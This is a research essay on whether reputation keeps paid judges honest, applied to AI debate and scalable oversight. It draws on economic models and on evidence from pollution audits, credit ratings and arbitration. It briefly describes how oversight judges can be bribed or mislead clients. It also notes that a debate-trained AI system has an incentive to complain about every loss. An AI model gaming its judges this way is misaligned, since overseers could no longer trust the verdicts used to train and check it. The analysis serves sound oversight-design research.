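Retirement weakens a judge's incentive to be honest even more than the table suggests. On her last case she has no future work to lose, so clients who know it is her last shouldn't trust her with it. But if nobody will hire her for that case, she has no future work to lose on the one before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that nobody knows when the work will end.

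If a dishonest judge can return under a new name, she loses only the cost of starting again. In the example, that is ten fees of $50, or slightly less than $500 after discounting, rather than the income from the rest of her career. A scheme that lets judges work anonymously therefore has to make a new identity expensive, or at least make newcomers wait for well-paid work.

Rare cases with large stakes cause a different problem, because the condition has to hold in each case separately. A judge may refuse small bribes in 999 routine disputes and accept $10,000 in the next. At p = 0.05, she would refuse the $10,000 only if her normal fee were about $2,050, and clients would have to pay that fee in the routine disputes too. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, one ruling on one sub-claim can decide a whole dispute, so a briber might pay as much for that ruling as the dispute is worth.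 A deposit that the judge forfeits for a bad verdict would increase what she can lose without raising every fee.

### Why honest sellers charge more than cost

Economists made this argument about sellers long before anyone proposed AI debate. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace it to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than workers of equal or greater skill because customers trusted them with precious metals. They also cite Becker and Stigler (1974), who considered how to pay law enforcers so that they would refuse bribes.

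In Klein and Leffler's model, firms promise high quality, customers can check it only after buying, and no court enforces the promise. The model otherwise favours reputation, since every customer learns by the next period if a firm has cheated anyone, and the firm can't return to the industry under a new name. Firms still always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price only just covers the cost of high quality. An honest firm therefore makes no profit by keeping its customers, while a firm that cheats makes a profit once. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so high-quality goods disappear from the market.

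The remedy is a price above cost. This also makes cheating more lucrative, because a cheat sells shoddy goods at the higher price and produces more of them. But the cheat collects the extra money only once, while an honest firm collects it every period. Klein and Leffler show that at an interest rate of 5%, a high enough price keeps firms honest unless cheating would let them increase their output more than twentyfold.

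A judge on a fixed fee is paid the same whatever she decides, so raising the fee increases V without changing the bribe. The exception is a careless judge who uses the time she saves to take more cases, since a higher fee also makes those extra cases more profitable.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how far above cost the price must be. Let H be the cost of high quality, L the cost of the lowest quality, P the price and r the interest rate per period. An honest seller makes P − H now and in every later period, which is worth (P − H)(1 + r)/r. A "fly-by-night" seller makes P − L once and leaves. Honesty is at least as profitable when

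P ≥ H + r(H − L).

For the judge, H is $30, L is zero and r is about 1%, so she would need a premium of only 30 cents above cost if clients noticed every careless case. When customers notice bad quality only some of the time, Shapiro divides r by the probability that they notice. That probability is 1.5% in the carelessness example, which raises the premium to $20.20, or 20 cents more than the $20 the judge makes on each case.

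Sellers also have to earn Shapiro's premium. A new seller has no reputation, so customers pay only the lowest-quality price at first, and the seller makes a loss on good products until customers learn how good they are. If newcomers could charge the full price immediately, fly-by-night sellers would enter, cheat once and leave. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes the later premium as compensation for this early investment. A new judge might have to do her first careful cases for nothing, which would deter dishonest judges but could also keep out good ones who can't afford to wait.

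Paying a premium is not always the best solution. In a survey of how people enforce incomplete contracts, MacLeod concludes that how well the repeat-purchase method works depends heavily on what is being sold, and that performance pay can often do better. But a client who can't tell whether a verdict is correct can't tie the judge's pay to its correctness.

### Income to lose, or a character to prove

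In Klein and Leffler's model, customers know that every seller would cheat if it paid, and a reputation is income that a seller can lose. If judges are like these sellers, one bad verdict doesn't show that a judge is greedier than the rest. Clients abandon her because each expects the others to leave too, and without their future work she would have no reason to be honest. If they all expected each other to forgive her, she could cheat again.

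Another line of theory treats a judge's reputation as a belief about what kind of judge she is. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, developed it in 1982. A standard example is a chain store that tries to scare off a series of competitors by threatening each with a price war. Price wars are costly, so the threat isn't credible on its own. But as Jurca and Faltings explain, it can become credible if competitors think the store might be the kind that always fights. An ordinary store can then fight a few early competitors to pass for that kind, and later ones may stay away.

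A judge can do the same. If clients believe that a few judges are incorruptible, an ordinary judge has a reason to refuse bribes so that clients will think she is one of them. If clients find out that she has taken a bribe, they know she can be bribed, and they leave for that reason, whatever other clients do.

Retirement is less of a problem for this theory. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a patient enough player can secure a minimum payoff by building such a reputation with a series of one-time opponents who see all its past behaviour. Their result holds even if the number of rounds is finite. A judge who might be incorruptible can therefore attract clients late in her career, and an ordinary judge has a reason to appear incorruptible until she is close to retiring.

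In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, a worker's ability is unknown. He works harder because employers will attribute some of the good results to talent. They expect this effort and allow for it, so a worker who stopped would look less able than he is. The incentive fades as employers learn how able he is. A judge's next verdict makes up an eleventh of her record after ten cases but only about a thousandth after a thousand, so an established judge has less to gain from working hard on any one case, unless clients think her ability may have changed.

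A client should therefore choose a judge differently under each theory. If reputation is income to lose, the client should ask how much future work the judge expects, and a clean record adds nothing by itself. If reputation is a belief about the judge's character or ability, the record is the main evidence, but the judge with the best record may also gain the least reputation from another honest verdict.

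### When a good reputation makes lying pay

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) applies the second theory to credit rating agencies, which assess how safe bonds and other securities are. The agencies argued that lax ratings would put their reputations at risk. Mathis and colleagues find that this risk keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

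Lo (2010), in *Reputation and Competition for Information Intermediaries*, restates the model without the other income. In each period a seller brings the agency a new product, which is good with probability λ, and the agency can see whether it is good. An honest agency always tells the truth, while an opportunistic one lies when lying is more profitable. The agency's reputation is the probability buyers assign to its being honest. The seller pays only for a good rating. Buyers try only products with a good rating and then learn their true quality, so they catch every lie.

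The agency's choice fits the honesty condition. Its gain from lying is the fee, and p is 1. An agency that always tells the truth collects the fee only for good products, so it makes λ times the fee per period on average. Honesty pays when

fee ≤ δ × λ × fee/(1 − δ).

The fee cancels out, leaving the condition 1 + λ ≥ 1/δ. When 1 + λ is less than 1/δ, an opportunistic agency with a high reputation lies every time. Paying it more doesn't help, because a higher fee raises the gain from lying and the value of future work in the same proportion. A judge whose fee doesn't depend on her verdict avoids this problem.

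It is less clear how often real agencies would meet Lo's condition for certain lying. If half the products are good, δ has to be below two-thirds, which is very impatient for an agency that rates many products a year. At δ = 0.99, fewer than about 1% of products would have to be good. But the model assumes that buyers catch every lie, which favors honesty. If they caught only one in twenty, at the same δ, lying would earn an agency more than honesty whenever fewer than about 20% of products were good. *Believe Only What You See*, a 2012 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that investors can verify ratings of ordinary bonds but effectively can't verify those of structured products.

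Other income helps keep an agency honest because lying puts that income at risk and can't increase it. Suppose the fee is $100, a fifth of products are good and δ is 0.8. Future ratings are then worth 0.8 × $20 ÷ 0.2 = $80, less than the $100 the agency can make by lying. If it also makes $5 a period from business that it would lose along with its reputation, its future income is worth $100, just enough to keep it honest. A judge's other work can keep her honest in the same way, provided the people who give her that work would hear about a bribe.

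In the model, buyers' confidence in an agency can also build up and then collapse. A good rating for a good product leaves the agency's reputation unchanged, because either kind of agency would have given it. A bad rating improves the agency's reputation, because an opportunist might have lied to collect the fee. Suppose buyers start with even odds that the agency is honest and think an opportunist gives half of all bad products a good rating. One bad rating raises the probability that the agency is honest to two-thirds, and a second raises it to 80%.

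When Lo's condition for certain lying holds, an opportunistic agency's reputation eventually becomes so good that the fee for a false rating is worth more than even a perfect reputation. The agency then lies about the next bad product, buyers find out, and its reputation falls from its peak to zero. An agency with no reputation earns nothing in this model, so confidence can build again only with a new agency, or perhaps with new managers whom buyers are willing to trust.

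More competition may make rating agencies less honest. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, finds that a second agency reduces the profit from rating good products, and therefore the value of a reputation, but not the gain from lying. Agencies therefore lie more often. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2022), in *Credit rating and competition*, also find more inflated ratings with two agencies than with one, although a new agency with a high reputation can still leave the market better off. In a model by Bizzotto, where a dishonest agency can demand a bribe for an undeserved rating, competing agencies don't receive the full return on a reputation for honesty.

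On the other side, Lo cites work by Johannes Hörner in which competition between sellers improves quality, because dissatisfied customers can switch to a better seller. Both effects would apply to judges. A scheme that sets judges' fees can stop competition from wiping out their profit on each case while still letting clients choose between them. Setting fees doesn't help if the pool is so large that each judge gets too few cases to care about, so the scheme would also have to limit the pool's size.

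The value of a reputation also changes with market conditions. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, finds that rating agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in booms than in recessions, especially if they expect conditions to return to normal. A judge would face a similar temptation during a brief rush of valuable disputes, when bribes are larger than usual and she expects only ordinary work afterwards.

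## What does a judge's record show, and to whom?

A bad verdict puts a judge's future work at risk only if somebody acts on it, the outcome shows who was right, and the news reaches the people who hire judges. The probability of detection can therefore be high for one verdict and close to zero for the opposite verdict in the same case. That gives a judge a reason to prefer the verdict nobody will test, even if her fee is the same for both.

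### Verdicts that nothing will test

If a judge rules that a program works and it crashes the next day, everyone who relied on her knows she was wrong. If she rules that a compound will cure a disease, it may take ten years to find out whether she was right. But if she wrongly rules that the program doesn't work, nobody installs it, so nobody finds out she was wrong.

*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) studies experts who protect their reputations by advising against action, which makes their advice hard to judge. In one example, Sarah advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If Rajeev never gets funding, Jamal can't learn whether the advice was good. Similarly, a journal referee who recommends rejection won't be embarrassed if the rejected paper stays obscure.

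In their model, an expert privately learns something about whether a project is good, and she wants people to think she is competent. The more promising people think the project is, the more of them try it, and the more everyone learns about its quality. When people already expect a project to be bad, she may call it bad even though she thinks it is probably good. Her report discourages them from trying it, so they learn less about its quality and are left with their original expectation, which matches her report.

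A good reputation can make this worse. People follow a respected expert more closely, so her "no" is more likely to stop them from finding out whether she was right. Camara and Dupuis find a range of starting beliefs for which a less respected expert can report credibly but a highly respected one can't, which they call the "Guru Effect".

The difference also affects how large a bribe must be. Suppose clients of the judge whose future work is worth $1,980 discover 40% of her wrong acceptances but only 2% of her wrong rejections. It would take more than $792 to make her accept a bad answer, but only about $40 to make her reject a good one. A company could therefore get a rival's correct answer thrown out cheaply.

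Which mistake is safer for a judge depends on whether whoever is harmed by the verdict can notice the error. In Knuteson's original protocol, a questioner with real evidence knows when the judge has wrongly rejected it, but the charity never hears about a false "right", so wrongful rejection is the riskier mistake there.

Scalable oversight is the hardest case, because people hire judges there for questions they can't check themselves. The losing debater may complain, but a system trained to win has an incentive to complain about every loss, even when the verdict is right. When a judge wrongly rejects an answer during training, the developer penalises it and the model gives fewer answers like it, so users never see what they missed. A wrongly accepted answer makes similar answers more common, so somebody may eventually run into one that fails, but it would be difficult to trace that failure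 to one verdict among thousands.

### Close cases make good judges look arbitrary

A client who can't check individual verdicts might look for patterns in the judge's whole record, such as a tendency to favour one side. *The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2022) explains why these patterns can mislead.

In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant dispute a sum v, and a hearing costs each of them c. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of his chance of winning and D the defendant's estimate of the same chance. They go to court only if

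Pv − c > Dv + c,

which means that their estimates differ by more than 2c/v. Otherwise some settlement suits both of them better.

Some cases are easy, and anyone who studies the arguments can see who should win. The rest are hard because the arguments are evenly balanced. If the judge studies every case, both sides can predict the result of an easy one, so they settle it. She decides a hard case by whatever leaning she already had, or more or less at random if she had none. Hard cases reach court when one side thinks it knows that she leans its way and the other side expects even odds.

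But if only hard cases reach the judge, studying them is a waste of time, because she would give the same verdicts without it. If she stops studying and litigants realise it, they have less reason to settle easy cases, and she will get about half of the easy ones wrong. She then has a reason to start studying again. Katz and Sandroni call this the "paradox of open methods".

The solution is for judges to study some of the cases. In an easy case that the plaintiff should win, a plaintiff who also believes that the judge leans his way is certain of winning. The defendant expects to lose if the judge studies the case and gives himself an even chance if she doesn't. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning therefore differ by half the probability that she doesn't study it. The two sides are indifferent between settling and going to court when that difference equals 2c/v, so judges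 study a case with probability 1 − 4c/v.

The judge must also be indifferent between studying a case and skipping the reading. Let k be her cost of studying a case and d her dislike of an avoidable error, both in dollars. If a share e of the cases in court are easy, an impartial judge who skips the reading makes an avoidable error in e/2 of all cases in court. She is indifferent when ed/2 = k, so e = 2k/d. This holds as long as biased judges make up no more than 4c/v of the total.

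Suppose the dispute is over $1,000 and a hearing costs each side $50. Studying a case costs the judge $30, she would pay $300 to avoid an error, and one judge in ten is biased. Under these assumptions, a fifth of the cases in court are easy, and judges study 80% of cases on average. Impartial judges study 89%. Even so, about 82% of an impartial judge's verdicts are no better than coin tosses, nearly all of them because the case was evenly balanced. About 1% of her verdicts are avoidable errors.

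A colleague who secretly decided every case by coin toss would make avoidable errors in 10% of cases. The good judge's record is therefore better by about nine cases in a hundred, and a client can identify those only if she knows which cases were easy. If studying a case cost $3 instead of $30, only 2% of the cases in court would be easy, and the good judge would look even more arbitrary. "The more arbitrariness, the better the system is," Sandroni says in Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025).

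Bias is just as hard to detect from a record. A judge with a very slight leaning will follow it in every balanced case, so her verdicts can look like a partisan's. Sandroni and Katz conclude in the published version of *The Judging Game* (2025) that, under certain conditions, nobody observing a good judge's decisions could tell them from political bias or a coin toss.

The model describes how rational judges would behave, and Katz and Sandroni don't claim that real judges always behave this way. It also assumes that the judge dislikes errors for their own sake. A judge who cares only about future work dislikes an error only as much as she expects it to reduce that work. If clients rarely detect errors, she may have too little reason to read anything.

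How far this applies to AI disputes depends on who decides which cases the judge hears. Christiano's betting scheme selects cases much as a court does, because Judy hears only the claims whose odds Alice and Bob can't agree on, so her record would be full of close cases. Knuteson's original protocol has no settlements. A questioner must bring her evidence to the judge however clear it is, so the easy cases stay in the record. A developer who trains models through debate can also choose debates for the judge at random, although letting agents resign would remove some of the clearest ones.

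The result also changes because arguing takes an AI system very little effort. In the model, as c falls towards zero, settling saves the parties almost nothing, so they will take an easy case to a hearing on a slight chance that the judge won't read it. Judges then have to study nearly every case.

### Siding with the expected answer

A judge can sometimes look more accurate by reporting something other than what she found. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who sees some private evidence, makes a report, and gains or loses reputation when the truth comes out. Neither the expert nor her audience knows exactly how able she is.

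Suppose half of all judges read a case correctly 90% of the time and the other half do no better than chance, so that a judge who doesn't know which kind she is has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. Everyone starts out 80% sure that an AI system's answer is right. The judge studies the case and finds that the answer seems to be wrong. The probability that it is right is now

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

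If clients assume that the judge honestly reports what she found, a report that proves correct raises their belief that she is able from 50% to 64%, and one that proves incorrect lowers it to 17%. Her expected reputation is then 47% if she reports "right" and 34% if she reports "wrong", so she reports "right".

Her answer is still the more likely one, since "right" has a 63% chance of being true, but it hides her doubts. A client who would spend a million dollars at 80% might not at 63%. And because she would report "right" whatever she found, a client who understands her position learns nothing from her report.

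In this example, judges report honestly only when the starting belief is between 30% and 70%. The range widens with the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time can contradict an answer that people think has an 85% chance of being right without hurting her reputation, but not one they think has a 95% chance. This is troubling for oversight because clients most need to hear about rare errors. Reporting one helps a judge's reputation only if she is more accurate than the AI system has been, which becomes harder as systems become more reliable.

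Asking the judge for finer detail doesn't solve the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when an expert's evidence can vary continuously, she almost never has a reason to report it exactly. In one version of their model, she can credibly say only whether it points above or below what people expected. Adding more experts with independent evidence doesn't make any of them report better, as long as each still cares about reputation in the same way. Payments that vary with the report could restore honesty, but a fixed fee rules them out.

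Some laboratory evidence supports the basic effect. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani paid people to build a reputation for being well informed. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but they also behaved in ways the standard theory didn't predict.

All of this assumes that the truth eventually comes out. If it never does, clients can compare the verdict only with what they already believed, and a judge has even more reason to agree with them.

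### When the honest verdict looks suspicious

Clients also wonder whether a judge is biased. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser wants what her client wants, but the client suspects her of having other motives. She may give him advice she believes is wrong so that he will trust her on more important matters later.

Suppose a judge often deals with the same AI developer, and clients think that one such judge in five always rules for the developer while the others are honest and never make mistakes. The developer is right half the time, but clients never find out when. After one ruling for the developer, the probability that the judge is biased rises from 20% to 33%. After one ruling against it, clients know she is honest. So an honest judge who cares enough about her next case will rule against the developer even when it is right. If clients could find out that the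 developer was right, ruling for it wouldn't hurt her reputation, because any honest judge would have done the same.

*Lecture 10* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024) presents Morris's model and the one in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) as examples of reputation leading to "pandering". In Ely and Välimäki's example, a car mechanic sees some cars that need a new engine and others that need only a tune-up, and the owners can't tell which they need. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good one wants to do the right repair, but every engine he replaces makes him look like a bad mechanic. If he cares enough about future business, he will give a tune-up to a car that needs a new engine. Motorists who foresee this don't hire him at all.

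An honest judge could lose her clients in the same way, by refusing to give a correct verdict because a corrupt judge would also have given it. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identify two important conditions for this collapse in *When is Reputation Bad?* Clients must be free to stay away, and anything the expert could do to attract them must have some chance of looking like something a bad expert would do.

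Some AI schemes would avoid the first condition by assigning judges to disputes. The judges wouldn't run out of work, but clients would still get the distorted verdicts. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run aims. A developer who buys thousands of verdicts has reason to hire a judge for a while to learn whether she is honest, but a customer with one dispute, like a motorist who needs one repair, has no reason to experiment.

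### Who is the judge trying to please?

Courts check some verdicts by letting the loser appeal. In *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, Levy (2005) studies judges who want an evaluator to think they interpret the law correctly. An appeal shows whether they did. But the chance of an appeal depends on the verdict, so a judge can influence whether anybody checks her work.

Levy finds that judges with career concerns contradict earlier decisions too often. A plausible reason is that an able judge can distinguish herself from a mediocre one only by departing from precedent. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert, by contrast, conforms because her audience will probably see the expected answer confirmed. Whether career concerns lead a judge to conform or dissent thus depends on how the people evaluating her learn about her mistakes.

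Shavell, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, is more optimistic about appeals. He argues that the threat of appeal discourages decisions that stray too far from what is socially desirable, and that it costs little when judges can predict which verdicts would be appealed and avoid them. The two views are compatible, because the prospect of appeal can deter a bribed or lazy verdict and still tempt an ambitious judge to be original. Both arguments depend on an appeal court that gets the answer right, and the hardest AI disputes may not have one.

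It also matters who evaluates a judge. Levy finds in *Careerist judges* (2003), an earlier version of her paper, that judges behave more efficiently when the public elects them than when superior judges appoint them. This doesn't imply that the parties to a dispute should choose their judge. Customers of vehicle inspection firms effectively choose theirs, and *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that Californians were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

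Giving each party a veto favours whichever side comes back more often, even though it looks fairer. Suppose a developer has a hundred disputes a year, each with a different customer, and either side can refuse a judge. A judge who rules against the developer may lose the other ninety-nine cases. If she rules against a customer, she loses nothing unless later customers can tell from her record that she favours the developer. They may not be able to, because a judge who sides with the developer in 80 cases out of 100 might be trying to please it, or the developer may have settled the cases it expected to lose.

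### What should clients know about the judges?

Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) find in *Anonymous Accountability* that publicly naming the judges who have conflicts of interest can weaken the incentive to be honest.

In one model, each expert on a panel gives a yes-or-no opinion under their own name. Each has some tie that makes one answer easier to give, such as past work for the company whose product the panel is assessing. Before the experts report, an auditor who knows about these ties commits to one of three policies: keep the ties secret, say which way each expert leans, or publish only how many lean each way. Any disclosure comes after the experts have submitted their opinions. Later everyone learns the right answer and revises their view of each expert's ability.

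Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how strongly reputation rewards an expert for following the evidence when it conflicts with her tie, which is the critical case. They start from a situation in which hardly any experts do this. For a large panel, the rewards under naming, secrecy and the count are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 5.

Naming the company an expert worked for does badly because it gives her an excuse that secrecy would remove. People who know about the tie give less weight to her opinion in the company's favour. But they also infer less about her ability if that opinion proves wrong, because they assume anyone with the same tie might have said the same.

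The count removes it as well, and makes dissent easier to see. If 25 of 40 experts lean towards "safe" but only 22 say "safe", at least three must have gone against their own leaning, although nobody knows which ones. Each opinion therefore affects how people interpret the others, which adds to the reward for following the evidence. For any given behaviour by the experts, readers learn exactly as much about the right answer from the opinions and the count as they would from the opinions and a full list of who leans which way.

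Publishing the count gives a stronger incentive than secrecy only when the panel has at least ten experts. With three, it gives about 58% of the incentive that secrecy does, which is still more than twice what naming them gives. With a single judge, publishing the count is the same as naming her. Most proposals for AI debate use one judge or a few, so secrecy would give the strongest incentive, but it would make the verdicts harder for clients to interpret.

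The ratio also describes only the first steps away from a panel in which everyone follows their ties. If all the experts already follow the evidence, naming and secrecy give them the same incentive. Even where the count makes a more honest outcome possible, everyone may still follow their ties. And the policy can't work if anyone can look up an expert's past employers.

Lukyanov and Salakhov also consider what happens if nobody ever learns the right answer, which is closer to scalable oversight. Near the same starting point, naming and secrecy then provide no incentive. In a large panel, the count still provides three-quarters of the incentive that secrecy provides when the right answer becomes known, because the experts' opinions serve as a check on each other. This result covers only small changes in behaviour and doesn't show that a whole panel would become honest. It also assumes that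 the experts form their opinions independently, which is doubtful if the judges all rely on the same AI assistant.

Clients who can't see a judge's full record may rely on whether other people hire her. Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) shows how this can prevent a good reputation from forming. In his model, a seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. Every buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose, but only a limited number of the seller's past actions.

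In his example, a seller who provides good quality makes 2 per period from buyers who trust her and loses 1 on a buyer who doesn't. Suppose that each time she provides good quality to a distrustful buyer, there is a small chance that the next buyer will trust her, and that buyers go on trusting her after that. If she discounts the next period by only 1%, her future with trusting buyers is worth 198 today, so a chance of about 0.5% is enough to make her accept the loss of 1. At that chance, she needs about 200 periods of good quality on average to win buyers' trust, and her losses in those periods use up everything she gains afterward. A more patient seller will accept even slower buyers.

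Pei claims only that this can happen, however patient the seller is, not that it always does. Showing each buyer a few more past actions doesn't rule it out. Inspecting a small fraction of products at random does help, if the good ones get a certificate that no bad product could get. In his model, the certificate works even if only the current buyers see it. Warning buyers about bad products isn't enough on its own.

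For judges, the equivalent would be occasional proof that a verdict was careful. A correct verdict on a planted case isn't quite proof, because a judge who tosses a coin will also get about half of the yes-or-no cases right. A judge's written reasons might be proof if they identified a flaw that nobody could find without reading the evidence.

A scheme for AI disputes could go further than Pei's markets and publish every verdict a judge has given. That would help an honest judge become known, but it could also bring back the mechanic's problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines what happens when motorists see only a mechanic's recent repairs. If they see a long stretch, suspicious-looking repairs drive customers away, and the loss of those customers puts off later ones. If they see a short stretch, they never learn enough to change their minds. Under this kind of limit,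 no length of record lets customers learn something useful without also tempting a good mechanic to do the wrong repair.

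## Has reputation kept paid judges honest in other fields?

Pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and arbitrators all depend on repeat business, and researchers have measured how this affects their verdicts. Reputation often made them less honest, because the people they judged could also hire them again. It seems to have worked better where clients stood to lose money from a false claim.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

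The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Under the ordinary rules, each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

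In principle, these auditors had a lot to lose by filing a false report. The regulator could strike them off and void their reports on other factories. They also needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

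The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, and put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited factories of this kind, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
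- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges' own. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In 29% of these ordinary audits, the auditor had reported pollution below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an impressive one. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

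The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The difference remained when the researchers compared each audit firm with itself, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the same name and certificate, these firms reported more truthfully on the factories the researchers had assigned to them than on the factories that had chosen them.

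This counts against the idea that reputation alone will keep a judge honest. The ordinary auditors cared about getting future work, but the factories that gave out that work wanted to pass, so an auditor needed what the researchers called a "reputation for leniency".

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, which is sensible but not something the experiment tests. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money and still take payments from the factory. If the colleges check readings but factories still choose their auditors, auditors can still win clients by being lenient. And if the researchers assign auditors but set the fee below the cost of the work,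 auditors have a reason to skip it.

The 80% figure also comes from auditors whose pay depended partly on accuracy, because the bonus was already in force when their audits were directly compared with ordinary ones. It therefore doesn't show what a flat fee can do. Duflo and colleagues report evidence, though not from random assignment, that the bonus improved accuracy by itself, and a judge on a fixed fee would have no such bonus.

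The higher fee probably wasn't enough on its own to make honesty worthwhile. It was about 21,000 rupees above the ordinary price, but visiting the factory and taking measurements cost about 26,000. An honest auditor under the new rules therefore made about 5,000 rupees less per factory, on average, than one who invented readings under the old rules. The scheme was also due to last only two years, so a place in it added little to V, the value of future work in the honesty condition g ≤ pV. The repeat visits raised p, the chance of detection, and the auditors may have worried more about losing their certificates, and with them their ordinary business, than about losing their places in the scheme.

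That condition multiplies pay by the chance of detection, so raising one does little when the other is close to zero. Some evidence from Buenos Aires fits this. According to Duflo and colleagues, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found in 2003 that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing there only when an audit was reasonably likely.

The first year of the Gujarat scheme closely resembles the arrangement designers of AI debate might want. An outsider chose the auditor, the fee was flat, and other experts repeated a sample of the work, although nobody had announced what would happen to an inaccurate auditor. The main difference is that a second team can get an independent reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, whereas a second judge of an AI dispute would read the same transcript and might be fooled by the same clever argument.

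Even in Gujarat, one mismatched reading proved little, because a factory's pollution varies from day to day. The bonus formula therefore averaged the differences over nine pollutants, and the researchers ranked auditors by the result. A client who checked a judge by repeating her work would also need to check many cases before drawing a conclusion.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A company that issues a bond usually pays for its credit rating, much as a factory in Gujarat pays for its audit. Mathis and colleagues showed in theory why a rating agency's concern for its reputation might not keep it honest. Some of the best evidence on whether reputation has kept agencies honest comes from comparing raters who shared a reputation but had different relationships with the client.

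In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single rating agency. One team dealt with the business side and rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of debt. An internal surveillance team also judged these securities and was more accurate, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked under the same company name, so the agency's reputation can't explain why one did better. Pressure to win business can explain it, although the teams may also have differed in skill or in what they knew.

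Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If the prospect of future work made judges more careful, we would expect the opposite. The investor-paid agency also depends on repeat business, but its clients lose money when it rates a bad bond too highly, so wanting future work gives it a reason to be accurate.

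Competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's rise as a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's in rating corporate bonds (*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, 2011). As Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

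Lo's model of competing agencies would predict this. But nobody assigned Fitch to markets at random, and its growth may have coincided with other changes that affected ratings. Corporate bonds are also easier to assess than the complex products at the centre of the 2008 crisis, so the study can't show how far competition contributed to the crisis.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This makes the agencies more like judges paid a fixed fee. An agency paid upfront keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, whereas in Lo's model it would lose the fee. But the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency, so an agency that gives a low rating could still lose future fees.

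### Arbitrators and the firms that keep coming back

Rating agencies and auditors examine one party's claims. Arbitrators decide between two opposing sides, which makes them a better comparison for the judge in an AI debate.

In the United States, disputes between investors and their brokers usually go to arbitration under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers. FINRA pays arbitrators a fixed fee for each hearing session, whatever they award. It sends both sides the same randomly generated list of candidates, and each side strikes out the names it doesn't want and ranks the rest, so arbitrators need the parties' approval to work again.

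Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined roughly 9,000 arbitration cases between brokerage firms and their customers in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). Some arbitrators consistently leaned towards firms and others towards customers. The industry-friendly ones were about 40% more likely to be selected for panels, even though the lists of candidates were randomly generated. Brokerage firms go through arbitration repeatedly, so they know which names to strike from the lists, while a customer with one dispute usually doesn't.

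The study isolates the choice of judge unusually well, because the candidates earn the same fee and the lists are random. It doesn't show which awards were correct, so an arbitrator who gives customers less than her colleagues do might be better at spotting weak claims. But in a model that Egan and colleagues fitted to the data, competition for appointments made all arbitrators more favourable to the industry.

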